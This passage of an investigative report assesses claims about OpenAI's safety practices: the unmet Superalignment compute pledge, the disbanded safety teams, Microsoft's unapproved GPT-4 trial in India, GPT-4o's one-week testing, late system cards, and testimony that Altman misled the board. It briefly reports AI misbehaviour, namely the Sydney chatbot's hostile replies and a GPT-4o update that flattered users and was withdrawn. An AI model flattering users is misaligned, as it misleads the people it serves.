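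OpenAI appears never to have published how much compute it has used for safety, under either definition, or a list of what it counts as safety work. The senators asked for a percentage only if OpenAI answered no to their question, and it answered yes. The company may have good commercial reasons to hide its total compute, but it could publish a percentage without revealing the total.

The claim that OpenAI never gave the Superalignment team anything near a fifth of its 2023 compute is *corroborated*. Whether the company broke its pledge is *disputed*, because OpenAI maintains that it is keeping it, and the weak and back-loaded readings of the pledge allow for that. The defence that OpenAI had promised the compute to safety work of every kind is *undercut* by its own announcement. The claim that it kept its best chips for products is also *disputed*, because only the researchers' belief and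 the company's denial are public.

### Spreading safety staff across the company

By the time Altman restated the pledge, OpenAI had disbanded the Superalignment team and reassigned its remaining members within the company. In their joint reply to Leike, Altman and Greg Brockman said they worked this way because they wanted "a very tight feedback loop" and "harmony of safety and capabilities", and they argued that empirical understanding could guide the company. Kahn took this to mean much more emphasis on testing the models OpenAI was building and less on theoretical ways to make future ones safe.

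There is a reasonable case for this design, made partly by people with no stake in defending Altman. Several AI safety experts told The Information that separating the team from the rest of OpenAI's research might have been a problem all along, partly because it can set the two sides against each other. Leike made a related point in 2023, when he told Filan that one reason to do this research at OpenAI was that his team could work closely with others, because methods that helped align the next model would show that the team's work was useful. A safety researcher who works alongside the people training a model may also hear about a problem months before a separate team would.

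The Information wrote that critics still had good reason for doubt, since the new structure seemed to put more power directly under Altman. He also sat on the new Safety and Security Committee, which was to advise the board and consisted of four of its eight members. Spreading the researchers across the company also makes the compute pledge harder to check. Anyone who sees a separate team's budget can compare it with the promise, but once the team's members work in a dozen places, even OpenAI's own managers would have to decide which of their experiments count. The arrangement also depends on the researchers staying, and Kokotajlo told Goldman that nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had already left.

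OpenAI dissolved its AGI Readiness team in October 2024. The team had studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them, and had worried especially about a few companies controlling too much AI capability. Rosie Campbell, a former member, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Piedmont Exedra reported that she told the jury team members could look for other jobs at the company, but she left because she saw no opening for the work she wanted to do. She thought OpenAI would find it difficult to achieve its mission without that kind of work.

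Musk's lawyers called Campbell as their witness, and she was describing her own prospects, not those of everyone on the team. Her testimony still shows a weakness in the argument for spreading researchers across other teams. A researcher who stays at OpenAI may have to drop their research if no product team needs anyone to study, say, the concentration of power. According to the report of her testimony, Campbell learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would disband the Superalignment team, which is about seven months too late. Kahn's date is more reliable because he reported the closure in the week it happened.

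In 2026 OpenAI dissolved a third group, the Mission Alignment team. The claim that OpenAI has repeatedly closed teams devoted to long-term safety is *borne out*, at least for Superalignment, whose closure the company confirmed. It is *untested* whether its staff now do less of this research than they did in separate teams, because OpenAI has not published the headcounts or budgets that would show it. According to Tech Brew, Altman gave the New Yorker only a loose assurance that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". When the magazine asked to interview researchers working on existential safety, meaning the prevention of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, a company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." That reply is weak evidence of what hundreds of researchers do, but OpenAI had used the words "human extinction" in the 2023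 announcement of its compute pledge.

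## Skipped safety reviews, short testing and late safety reports

When Jan Leike left OpenAI, he criticized its safety processes as well as its culture. One of the most formal of those processes was review by the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft, its biggest investor. The board was supposed to check new models for major risks before public release.

Microsoft described the procedure in a policy paper for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit. A model that reached any of the capability levels the two companies had agreed on needed a review before it was first released or used in a product. Staff wrote up the risks they had found, how they measured them and what they did to reduce them. Their evidence could include outside evaluations and adversarial testing, in which people try to make a model misbehave. Microsoft then reviewed the finished product separately, since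 it could add filters and other protections at that stage.

According to the paper, the companies established this process in 2021 and had used it for several frontier models, including GPT-4. The description includes no penalty for a company that went ahead without approval.

### The test in India

On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had given replies such as "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not confirm that the replies were genuine, but they resembled what journalists got from the new Bing chatbot the following February. Microsoft confirmed that month that Sydney was a precursor of the new Bing. Semafor pointed out that Microsoft had not at first revealed that it had tested the chatbot in India. Outsiders still did not know which model Sydney had used, or whether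 anyone had approved the trial.

Daniel Kokotajlo addressed both points in June 2024. On 4 June he and other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to let employees raise safety concerns without fear of retaliation. He also posted a statement that day, which thezvi reproduces in *OpenAI #8*. He wrote that he had expected OpenAI to invest much more in safety research as its systems improved, but that it never did. He made his claim about India in an interview with the New York Times, which the NZ Herald reprinted, and not in the statement.

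Kokotajlo told the Times that in 2022 Microsoft had quietly tested a version of Bing in India that some OpenAI employees believed contained the unreleased GPT-4. He said he had been told that Microsoft did so without the Deployment Safety Board's approval, but did not claim to have seen any records. He also said that the board did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing Bing more widely after it received reports of the product's strange behaviour.

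Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, denied this, saying the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft had first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had reviewed and approved it.

The denial made Kokotajlo's claim look weak. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* called it his only specific complaint in the Times article and warned that anyone hoping for dramatic allegations would be disappointed. Platformer also said the complaint was about a release without proper testing. Kokotajlo had actually complained about a release without approval. The two are different because a company can test a model for weeks and still release it before the reviewers have seen the results.

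Shaw's reference to a "predecessor" does not quite match Microsoft's own paper, in which the company said that the joint board's processes dated from 2021 and had covered GPT-4. The body may have changed its name or membership since then, but by Microsoft's account some form of joint review already existed when the Indian trial took place.

### Microsoft's reversal and Campbell's testimony

The New Yorker returned to the episode in April 2026, in a passage that thezvi quotes. It reported that Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT in India before completing a required safety review, and that Altman had spent many hours briefing OpenAI's directors without mentioning it. An employee took Tasha McCauley, then on the board, aside as she was leaving a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, told the magazine that the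 breach "just was kind of completely ignored".

Microsoft also changed its account, confirming that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India after Shaw had denied this to the Times, according to the Indian news outlet Madhyamam. Madhyamam says the confirmation followed the New Yorker article, nearly two years after the denial. It is the only source for that date, and the correction may have come earlier. The reversal doesn't show that Shaw lied, because a spokesperson at a company that large relies on what others tell him.

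Rosie Campbell also gave sworn evidence about the test at the Musk trial in May 2026. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she said Microsoft deployed a version of GPT-4 in India, through Bing, before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. She said the model itself did not present a huge risk, but the precedent mattered because the technology was becoming more powerful and the company needed safety processes that it followed "reliably".

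Campbell testified for Musk in his case against OpenAI, but she played down the danger when exaggerating it would have helped him. OpenAI's lawyers also got her to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, the lab Musk founded. That comparison had no bearing on what happened in India.

Campbell, Hilton and Kokotajlo all worked at OpenAI and may have heard the story from the same colleagues. Hilton and Kokotajlo also signed the same open letter. The agreement among the three is therefore weaker evidence than three separate eyewitness accounts would be. Microsoft's confirmation is stronger evidence because Microsoft ran the test and had previously denied using the model.

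The claim that the Indian test used an early GPT-4 is *borne out*, although the admission came from OpenAI's partner and was made public in a news report. The claim that Microsoft began before the safety board had approved the model is *corroborated* by Campbell's testimony and Hilton's account. What the safety board did next is *disputed*. Hilton supports Kokotajlo's view that nobody acted, while Microsoft said in 2024 that reviewers approved the wider release. Both could be right if the reviewers approved the 2023 launch without taking up the complaints from India, but there is no public record of what they discussed.

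### Whether a low-risk breach matters

If the model was as harmless as Campbell thought, the missing approval may seem a technicality. Technology companies often try products on a small group first, which can reveal faults that laboratory tests miss. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* quotes Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice-president, as saying in February 2023, "You can't build the perfect product in a lab." William Saunders took the opposite view in the Times, saying he had not signed up for an attitude of putting things into the world and fixing them afterwards.

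Mehdi's argument supports running small trials, but not starting them without permission, since a safety board can approve a small trial too. A company also cannot excuse a missing review by saying the model was harmless, because the review is how it is supposed to find out whether the model is harmless. Rules that staff skip whenever they feel confident will fail when that confidence is misplaced.

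David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert for Musk's side, made a similar point at the trial. According to Piedmont Exedra, he said that a non-profit's directors cannot accept a skipped safety review even if the model turns out to be safe. He was answering a question about another model, GPT-4 Turbo. Musk's lawyers alleged that Altman had released it without a review after falsely saying that none was necessary. They had asked Schizer to assume that this was true, so his opinion is not evidence that it happened. Fortune (2024) reported that Helen Toner, another former director, has also accused Altman of giving the board inaccurate information about safety processes.

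In thezvi's view, the Indian trial did lasting damage by putting the idea of Sydney into the text that later models trained on. But the worldwide launch in February 2023 produced far more writing about Sydney than a support forum thread could. Microsoft says reviewers had approved that launch, so most of this damage would have occurred without the trial.

The episode is also weaker evidence about OpenAI's conduct than about Microsoft's. Madhyamam reports that Microsoft ran the Indian test against OpenAI's advice. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* relays a similar Wall Street Journal account, in which OpenAI warned Microsoft about the risks of building a Bing chatbot on the unreleased GPT-4. If these reports are right, people at OpenAI saw the problem but could not make Microsoft wait. A joint board that one partner could ignore was a weak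 safeguard, and Kokotajlo had offered the episode as an example of safety procedures that rarely slowed anything down.

OpenAI's leaders were responsible for how they responded to the breach. The New Yorker reports that Altman left it out of his briefings and that a director learned of it by chance. TechCrunch reports that the deployment in India was one of the warning signs that led the directors to dismiss him in November 2023.

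### A week to test GPT-4o

By then, OpenAI had begun to write down its own rules for testing. Its Preparedness Framework covers catastrophic risks, which the company defined as those that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severely harm or kill many people. OpenAI's first big chance to apply the framework was GPT-4o, which it launched on 13 May 2024.

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that testers had compressed the evaluations into one week to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. Three people familiar with the matter, who spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation, said members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began.

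A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, confirmed that the evaluations took one week and said the timing had been "squeezed". He maintained that a week was enough to complete them and gave an unusually detailed account of how the team had prepared.

He had realised by April that time would be tight and had agreed a fallback plan with Mira Murati and other leaders. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team held rehearsals in the weeks before the launch and arranged for human evaluators in several cities to start as soon as the model was ready, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reads the risk scores and advises OpenAI's leaders, that the group would have little time to analyse the results.

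Lindsey Held, a company spokesperson, said OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process", although the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said the company had tested the model extensively, both internally and externally, and had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. OpenAI also committed to allowing more time in future. The preparedness representative said the team was rethinking its approach and did not want to repeat the experience.

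The claim that OpenAI squeezed these tests into a week is *borne out*. Whether the tests were too weak is *disputed*. Nobody quoted in the article identified a danger that the testers missed, and employees had expected the model to pass. Given the model's capability, a month of testing might well have led to the same decision.

The fallback plan is the strongest part of OpenAI's defence because it gave the company a way to act on a bad result. But it also let OpenAI keep its launch date whatever the tests found. The leaders chose the date first, and the testers worked within it. This supports Leike's claim about priorities more than it supports a claim that GPT-4o was dangerous.

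Saunders told a podcast interviewer that before he resigned, he had also noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. He left three months before GPT-4o's launch, so he was describing earlier products, which suggests that the rush in May was not an isolated lapse.

### From months to days

OpenAI tested GPT-4 for much longer, spending about six months on its safety before launching it in March 2023, and brought in outside specialists to look for dangerous uses. Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations studied how the model might help someone attack military computer systems, and told the Financial Times (2023) that she had not expected it to give such a detailed guide. She and other security testers found that the model's answers became considerably safer during testing.

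When testers find a fault early, the company has time to retrain the model and test it again. After a one-week test that ends just before a launch, the company usually has to either delay the launch or accept the fault.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with the process, that OpenAI had cut the time for testing its newest models from months to days. Some testers had less than a week to examine o3, a model built to work through problems in steps, before its planned release. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into testing.

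Steven Adler, who had left OpenAI a few months earlier, raised a more specific objection in the same article. OpenAI had said it would further train customised versions of its models on dangerous subjects and test how much harm a determined user could do with them. Adler said the public ought to know if the company was not doing this for its latest models. His objection is easier to check than a general charge of haste because OpenAI could document that it had run the tests.

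OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. OpenAI's point about efficiency concedes that testing took less time, so the claim that it shortened its tests is *borne out*. The claim that the tests became less thorough is *disputed*.

The number of days spent testing is an imperfect measure of thoroughness. Automated tests can put thousands of questions to a model in an afternoon, and testers in 2025 could reuse questions and methods that earlier testers had to invent for GPT-4. But automated tests mostly check for problems that someone has already thought of. Specialists still need time to probe a new model for new kinds of misuse, and this slower work uncovered some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities two months into testing.

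### Models that arrived before their safety reports

Most people outside a lab have to rely on its system card, or model card, for its test results. Several labs released models in 2024 and 2025 before publishing the cards for them.

| Model | Lab | Launch | Safety report | Delay | Lab's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | 87 days | Gave summary risk ratings at launch and said a full card would follow |
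| Deep Research | OpenAI | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days | Said it had tested before launch; published the card as it widened access |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 14 April 2025 | No separate card | – | Said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days | Said the first release was experimental |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days | No clear public explanation; an adviser said that xAI had tested for dangerous capabilities |

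The launch dates in the table are when customers could first use each model. Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, was at first available only to subscribers on OpenAI's most expensive plan. Google first released Gemini 2.5 Pro as "experimental", but within days people could use it for free. The label may have led them to expect faults, but it did not reduce any risk from misuse.

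OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4.1 has more substance. Two days after releasing it, the company launched o3, which was more capable in many respects, and published a system card with it. OpenAI later put some of GPT-4.1's test results on a web page that covers several models. But OpenAI decides for itself which models count as frontier models, so it could avoid an awkward report by not counting a model as one.

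It is less clear whether the delays broke a promise. In July 2023 OpenAI, Google and other companies told the White House they would publish reports on significant new models, including safety evaluation results. The commitment set no deadline and covered only models more powerful than those already available. A report that arrived 87 days after the launch could still satisfy the wording, but it defeated much of the purpose, because millions of people were using the model before outsiders could question the results. xAI did not sign that commitment, but it joined a later, more general set of commitments in Seoul in May 2024.

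The dates on the labs' own pages show that models came out before their safety reports, so that claim is *borne out*. Whether each delay also broke a commitment is *disputed*, and the strongest defence is OpenAI's for GPT-4.1.

### From a late report to a poor test

A late system card is only weak evidence about how well a lab tested its model, although critics often treat a missing card as a sign that the lab did not test properly. A lab may finish good tests on time and then spend weeks writing them up, removing details that would help an attacker and getting lawyers to approve the text. A short report published on time may also describe poor tests.

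OpenAI gave testers only a week with GPT-4o and published the model's system card late. Evidence of the short testing period came from people who knew about the testing and from OpenAI's own representative. The card's lateness was not evidence of short testing, since publishing it on launch day would not have given testers more time.

The same caution applies to a thin report. Google's first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro gave few details about tests for dangerous capabilities. Google may not have run them, or it may have chosen not to describe them. xAI's adviser said the lab had tested Grok 4, but readers had no results to examine until August. A card published six weeks after a launch can include work done in the meantime, so only dated results would show what the company's leaders knew when they approved the release.

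Better evidence of poor testing would be a tester's account of work they had to leave out, a log showing that the lab changed the model after its last test, or a fault that appeared after release but that a reasonable test should have caught. The best-known example of such a fault is the flattery of users that led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in April 2025.

By the end of 2025, developers were publishing safety reports on time more often. OpenAI released GPT-5's system card with the model in August, and Google did the same for Gemini 3 Pro in November. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, made much of this voluntary practice mandatory. It requires developers to publish a report by the day they release a new frontier model. The largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

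TechCrunch reported in May 2026 that OpenAI publishes evaluations of its models and a safety framework but declined to comment on its current approach to aligning AGI. OpenAI had hired a new head of preparedness, Dylan Scandinaro, from Anthropic that February. Under SB 53, he and his counterparts at other labs decide how long their tests should last. When the Washington Post reported on GPT-4o's week of testing, Andrew Strait, a former Google DeepMind researcher then at the Ada Lovelace Institute, said the public had "no meaningful assurances" that labs faithfully followed their internal policies. A system card published on time can describe such a policy and its results, but outsiders still need testers' accounts or internal records to learn whether anyone skipped a step.

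## Claims that OpenAI's leaders misled the board and staff

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. It gave no examples, so outsiders had almost no evidence for judging the charge. Employees revolted, Altman was chief executive again within a week, and three of the four directors who had voted him out left the board.

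Fortune (2025), citing the journalist Karen Hao, reported that Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, had told colleagues in 2023 that she was not comfortable with Altman leading the company to AGI. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, had said he did not think Altman should "have the finger on the button". Sutskever resigned in May 2024, six months after urging the directors to dismiss Altman, yet he said on leaving that he was confident OpenAI would build safe AGI.

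### Amodei's notes and Sutskever's memo

Dario Amodei led research at OpenAI until he left in 2020 to found Anthropic. He took more than 200 pages of notes there, according to Tech Brew. One of the most specific episodes concerns Microsoft's first investment, in 2019. OpenAI's charter had a "merge and assist" clause, under which the company might stop competing with another AGI project and help it instead. Amodei put protecting this clause at the top of a list of safety demands, and Altman agreed. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block any merger.

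The New Yorker, which thezvi quotes, reports that Altman denied the provision existed, and that Amodei read it aloud to him and then made another colleague confirm it. Altman told the magazine that he did not remember this. The contract could show whether Microsoft had such a power, but only the people present know what Altman said about it. He may not have known what was in the final draft, since he had little to gain from denying a clause that Amodei was holding. The claim that he denied it is *untested*.

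Months later, according to the notes, Altman told Amodei and his sister Daniela that he had heard on "good authority" from a senior executive that they were plotting a coup. Daniela Amodei fetched the executive, who denied saying anything. Altman then denied making the accusation, according to someone briefed on the exchange, and Daniela Amodei told him he had just made it. Altman says he accused them only of "political behavior".

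Sutskever's complaint had more immediate consequences. In autumn 2023 he sent a 52-page memo to the three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. According to Readwise's copy of the New Yorker article, the group had by then spent weeks discussing whether Altman and Greg Brockman were fit to run the company. On the first page, Sutskever accused Altman of lying, undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He sent the memo by disappearing email because he feared a leak. He later testified that he did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make [the discussions] disappear". He wrote a similar memo about Brockman, which may be why the New Yorker counted about seventy pages and Sutskever counted 52.

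The New Yorker found no "smoking gun" in either man's papers. The incidents it lists include Altman offering one job to two people and giving contradictory accounts of who would appear on a live stream. Neither would normally get a chief executive fired. Sutskever argued that the incidents were serious when taken together, and that a person who behaved this way should not be in charge of building AGI. But his argument depended on the accounts of those incidents being accurate, and in 2023 nobody outside OpenAI could check them.

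### What former colleagues said under oath

Elon Musk's lawsuit made it possible to check some of these claims. Musk co-founded OpenAI, gave it $38 million and left its board in 2018. He sued in 2024, alleging that Altman and Brockman had abandoned the company's charitable mission and enriched themselves. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* describes how Musk's lawyers used former colleagues' testimony to attack Altman's credibility, although his honesty was not one of the legal claims.

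In a video deposition played on 6 May, Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need to go before the Deployment Safety Board. A lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, and she replied, "No." According to techyes (2026), which carries The Verge's report, she had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel.

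Murati's wider complaint was that Altman was "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports that she also accused him of setting executives against one another and of sometimes deceiving her. But she told the lawyers that her criticism was "completely management related". She said that he made a hard job harder, and did not claim that he had put the public in danger.

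The jury saw McCauley's deposition the next day. She grouped the directors' worries about Altman into "buckets", which were that he resisted oversight, that he lied, and that senior staff were complaining about him. Piedmont Exedra quotes her as saying, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." She also said the board had heard that others at the company were copying his dishonesty. Her strong language favored Musk's side, and Atkins (2026) drew on it for the headline *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*.

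*Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, a Business Insider article reprinted by Sarkariforms, reports that McCauley also told the jury Altman had wrongly claimed a legal exemption before GPT-4 Turbo's launch in India. This account seems to combine two episodes, since Microsoft's unapproved test in India took place in late 2022, about a year before GPT-4 Turbo came out.

Toner, whose video testimony the jury saw the same week, was more measured. She said the directors had acted on "a pattern of behavior" rather than any single cause. The pattern concerned Altman's "honesty and candor" and his resistance to oversight, and the directors' discussions began when Sutskever confided in her, according to Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*.

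Some of the directors' complaints were about omissions rather than false statements. Shivon Zilis, a former board member, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" because OpenAI had released ChatGPT without telling the directors. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, so her testimony alone would be weak evidence. But the New Yorker separately reported that Altman left the Indian test out of his briefings. The claim that he did not tell the board about important matters is *corroborated*.

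When Altman became chief executive, he agreed with Brockman and Sutskever that he would resign if both of them asked him to. All three men confirmed this to the New Yorker, so the existence of the pact is *borne out*. Brockman called it informal and said Altman had offered it out of altruism, over his and Sutskever's objections. The directors, who were supposed to decide who ran the company, were alarmed when they learned of it.

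Sutskever took the stand on 11 May and confirmed the memo's charge of a "consistent pattern of lying". In his deposition of 1 October 2025, he had said that he considered Altman's removal for at least a year, but that it had not seemed feasible while most of the board was friendly with Altman. He collected the screenshots after the independent directors, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had any. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) gives the impression of a year-long investigation, which is more methodical than what he described in the deposition.

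### Altman's answers

Altman testified on 12 May that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" and that he disagreed with the witnesses who had portrayed him as dishonest. When Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, asked whether he always told the truth, Altman replied, "I'm sure there are some times in my ..." according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Molo also asked whether business associates had called him a liar, and Altman said he had heard people say so. These answers concede very little, since hardly anyone could truthfully claim never to have lied.

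Molo had a stronger point about Altman's 2023 statement to the US Senate that he had no equity in OpenAI. Altman admitted at the trial that he held an indirect stake through Y Combinator, the start-up incubator he used to run, which had invested in OpenAI. His lawyers then complained in a brief of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations", Tech Brew reported. His Senate answer was incomplete at best, but he might have thought it accurate because he held no shares in his own name. It is also not direct evidence of what he told the board.

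The New Yorker reports that on a call after Altman's dismissal, the directors pressed him to admit a pattern of deception. People on the call recalled him saying, "I can't change my personality." Altman told the magazine he did not remember it. The remark could be a confession or exasperation at having just lost his job.

### How much of the memo Sutskever had checked

Four former insiders testified to much the same thing, but Sutskever's deposition shows that on some points there was only one witness. Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, asked him where each part of the memo had come from. Most of the screenshots, and perhaps all of them, came from Murati.

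| Subject in the memo | Where Sutskever got it | Who else could have confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether lawyers had exempted GPT-4 Turbo from review | Murati's screenshots | Kwon; Sutskever did not ask him |
| Why Altman left Y Combinator | Murati, relaying Brad Lightcap, a senior OpenAI executive | Lightcap; Sutskever did not ask him |
| Why Brockman left his previous employer, Stripe | Murati | Brockman; Sutskever did not ask him |
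| Altman setting Daniela Amodei against Murati | Murati | Daniela Amodei |
| Altman retaliating after Murati gave him feedback | Murati's material | Diane Yoon, who attended meetings between them; Sutskever did not ask her |
| Altman giving Sutskever and the researcher Jakub Pachocki conflicting accounts of how the company would run | Partly his own experience | Pachocki |

Sutskever said it had not occurred to him to speak to the people named. "I fully believed the information that Mira was giving me," he told Eddy. He didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had eventually gone through the safety board, or whether Altman had wanted it to, though at the time he had thought he knew. He said no new facts had changed his mind about Altman, but he had learned how much first-hand knowledge matters.

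The memo recommended that the directors inquire further by speaking to several people, including Bob McGrew, the head of research. Sutskever did not know whether they had. He later called the process "rushed" and attributed this to the board's inexperience.

McCauley said she had received dozens of pages of examples from Sutskever, and he had received most of his from Murati. If McCauley learned about GPT-4 Turbo that way, then the memo, her deposition and Murati's deposition are one account of the episode rather than three separate ones. That account is still first-hand, because Murati says Altman made the statement to her.

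Whether Altman misinformed Murati about the exemption is *disputed*. The evidence favours her, because she described a specific conversation under oath and said she had checked the answer with Kwon, whereas Altman's public denial was general. Kwon's account could largely settle the matter, but it does not appear to be public. Even if he agreed with her, Altman might have misunderstood the lawyers. The allegation that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a review is *untested*, since Sutskever could not say what happened and Musk's governance expert only assumed it was true.

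The broader complaint, that Altman changed his account of things depending on his audience, is *corroborated* by several independent sources. Amodei wrote his notes years before Sutskever's memo, and the two men were not allies. In the deposition, Sutskever criticised Altman for not rejecting Amodei's demands to run all research and have Brockman dismissed, which he thought unfair. Yet both men described this behaviour, and Murati described the same from her own dealings with Altman.

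It is harder to establish that Altman meant to deceive them. TechCrunch says Sutskever and Murati had complained about his conflict-averse management style. Someone who dislikes conflict may agree with each person in turn and hope the contradictions resolve themselves. But an unnamed board member told the New Yorker that Altman had a strong wish to please people and almost no concern about the consequences of deceiving them. The known incidents fit either description, so the charge of deliberate lying remains *disputed*.

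### The witnesses' interests

Several of Altman's critics now compete with him. Amodei runs Anthropic, Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, and Murati runs Thinking Machines Lab. OpenAI's lawyers had reason to ask about ties to competitors, and they asked Sutskever about Toner in particular.

Sutskever recalled that on the weekend after Altman's dismissal, Toner told the board about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call about it. Toner seemed to him the most supportive director, while he was "very unhappy" about the idea. The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised. If Sutskever's memory is right, at least one of the directors who removed Altman was open to giving Altman's job to a rival. That is a reason for caution about Toner's judgement of Altman, but it doesn't explain why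 Sutskever, who opposed the merger, had already reached the same view.

But testimony that harmed Altman could have cost Sutskever a good deal of money. When he gave his deposition, he still owned part of OpenAI, his stake had grown in value, and he thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. Some less prominent critics also had money at risk. In April 2025, twelve former employees, including Rosie Campbell and Steven Adler, asked to submit an argument to the court in the Musk case. One of them, Todor Markov, told Fortune (2025) that much of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he would lose "a lot of money" if Musk won.

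Murati may also have had reasons to keep quiet. The New Yorker reported that after she left, Josh Kushner, an investor close to Altman, called her, praised her leadership and said he was "concerned about" her reputation. The magazine took this as a veiled threat. Kushner's representative said the account lacked context, and Altman said he had not known about the call.

### What Altman told staff

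There was less in the lawsuit about ordinary employees, but The New Yorker reports one case involving Jan Leike. In February 2024, many OpenAI employees first learned from the Wall Street Journal that Altman was planning a chip venture costing between five and seven trillion dollars. Altman told an internal meeting that the safety teams had been "looped in". Leike wrote to urge him not to suggest falsely that they had approved the project.

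The wording is consistent with both men's positions. "Looped in" may mean only that someone had told the safety teams about the plan, but staff who were worried about it could easily have taken it as approval. Leike was in a position to know what his own team had agreed to, but the exchange appears only in the New Yorker's account. His implied claim that Altman was misleading staff is *untested*. Altman's denial that he knew about the exit papers raised a similar difficulty, because it also depended on what he knew when he spoke.

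In an older case, it is *disputed* how Holden Karnofsky, then a director, voted on the creation of OpenAI's profit-making arm, and unusually there are documents on both sides. Karnofsky objected because he thought the deal undervalued the non-profit. Notes from the time record that he voted against it, but the official minutes record an abstention. The New Yorker reports that his vote was changed after the board's lawyer warned that a dissent might invite investigation, and that he apparently did not consent to the change. OpenAI supplied the minutes and said several employees remembered an abstention. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, so neither he nor OpenAI is a detached witness.

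### Why critics wanted Altman back

Some of the people who criticised Altman helped to reinstate him. Murati testified that she wanted him to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. She said OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Sutskever changed sides within days and signed the employees' letter calling for Altman's return. He said he did so to try to save the company. Toner had told executives that letting OpenAI collapse could be consistent with its mission. Sutskever thought that could be true in extreme circumstances, but not in these.

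Campbell signed the same letter. She told the jury she had expected that OpenAI's staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. She later worried that the new board's directors lacked their predecessors' experience with safety.

None of these three gave Altman's honesty as the reason for supporting him. Each would have had much the same motive to sign if everything in Sutskever's memo were true, so their support does little to show that it was false. Their support does show that people who knew Altman well preferred him to the alternative and thought the board's remedy was worse than the problem.

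### The WilmerHale review

The best institutional evidence in Altman's favor is the review that followed his return. A special committee of two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine his dismissal. In March 2024, OpenAI announced that the firm had found a breakdown in trust between Altman and the previous board, but no conduct that required his removal.

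WilmerHale could question people who had been involved, and it interviewed Sutskever. In his deposition, he said he knew of no reason to doubt Taylor's and Summers's independence, though he was too far removed from the review to judge its integrity. His answer on their independence is a modest point in the review's favour, especially as he had wanted Altman dismissed.

But OpenAI published no written report, so readers cannot tell which incidents the lawyers examined, whether they spoke to Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo, or what they made of Murati's screenshots. The announced conclusion also leaves open whether Altman misled the directors, which was the question the board had raised. A reviewer could decide that he had misled them several times and still think that this did not require his dismissal. The directors could have lost trust in him because he lied to them or because they misjudged him.

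The New Yorker reported that many current and former employees were shocked by how little the company disclosed. Who received briefings on the review's findings is *disputed*. Altman told the magazine he believed that every director who joined after his return had received an oral briefing, but a person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie". Some directors said that continuing doubts might make another investigation necessary. The blogger thezvi, interpreting the magazine's reporting, calls the review "mostly fake", arguing that it looked only for narrow evidence of possible crimes. Outsiders cannot confirm this without a report.

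### The verdict of 18 May 2026

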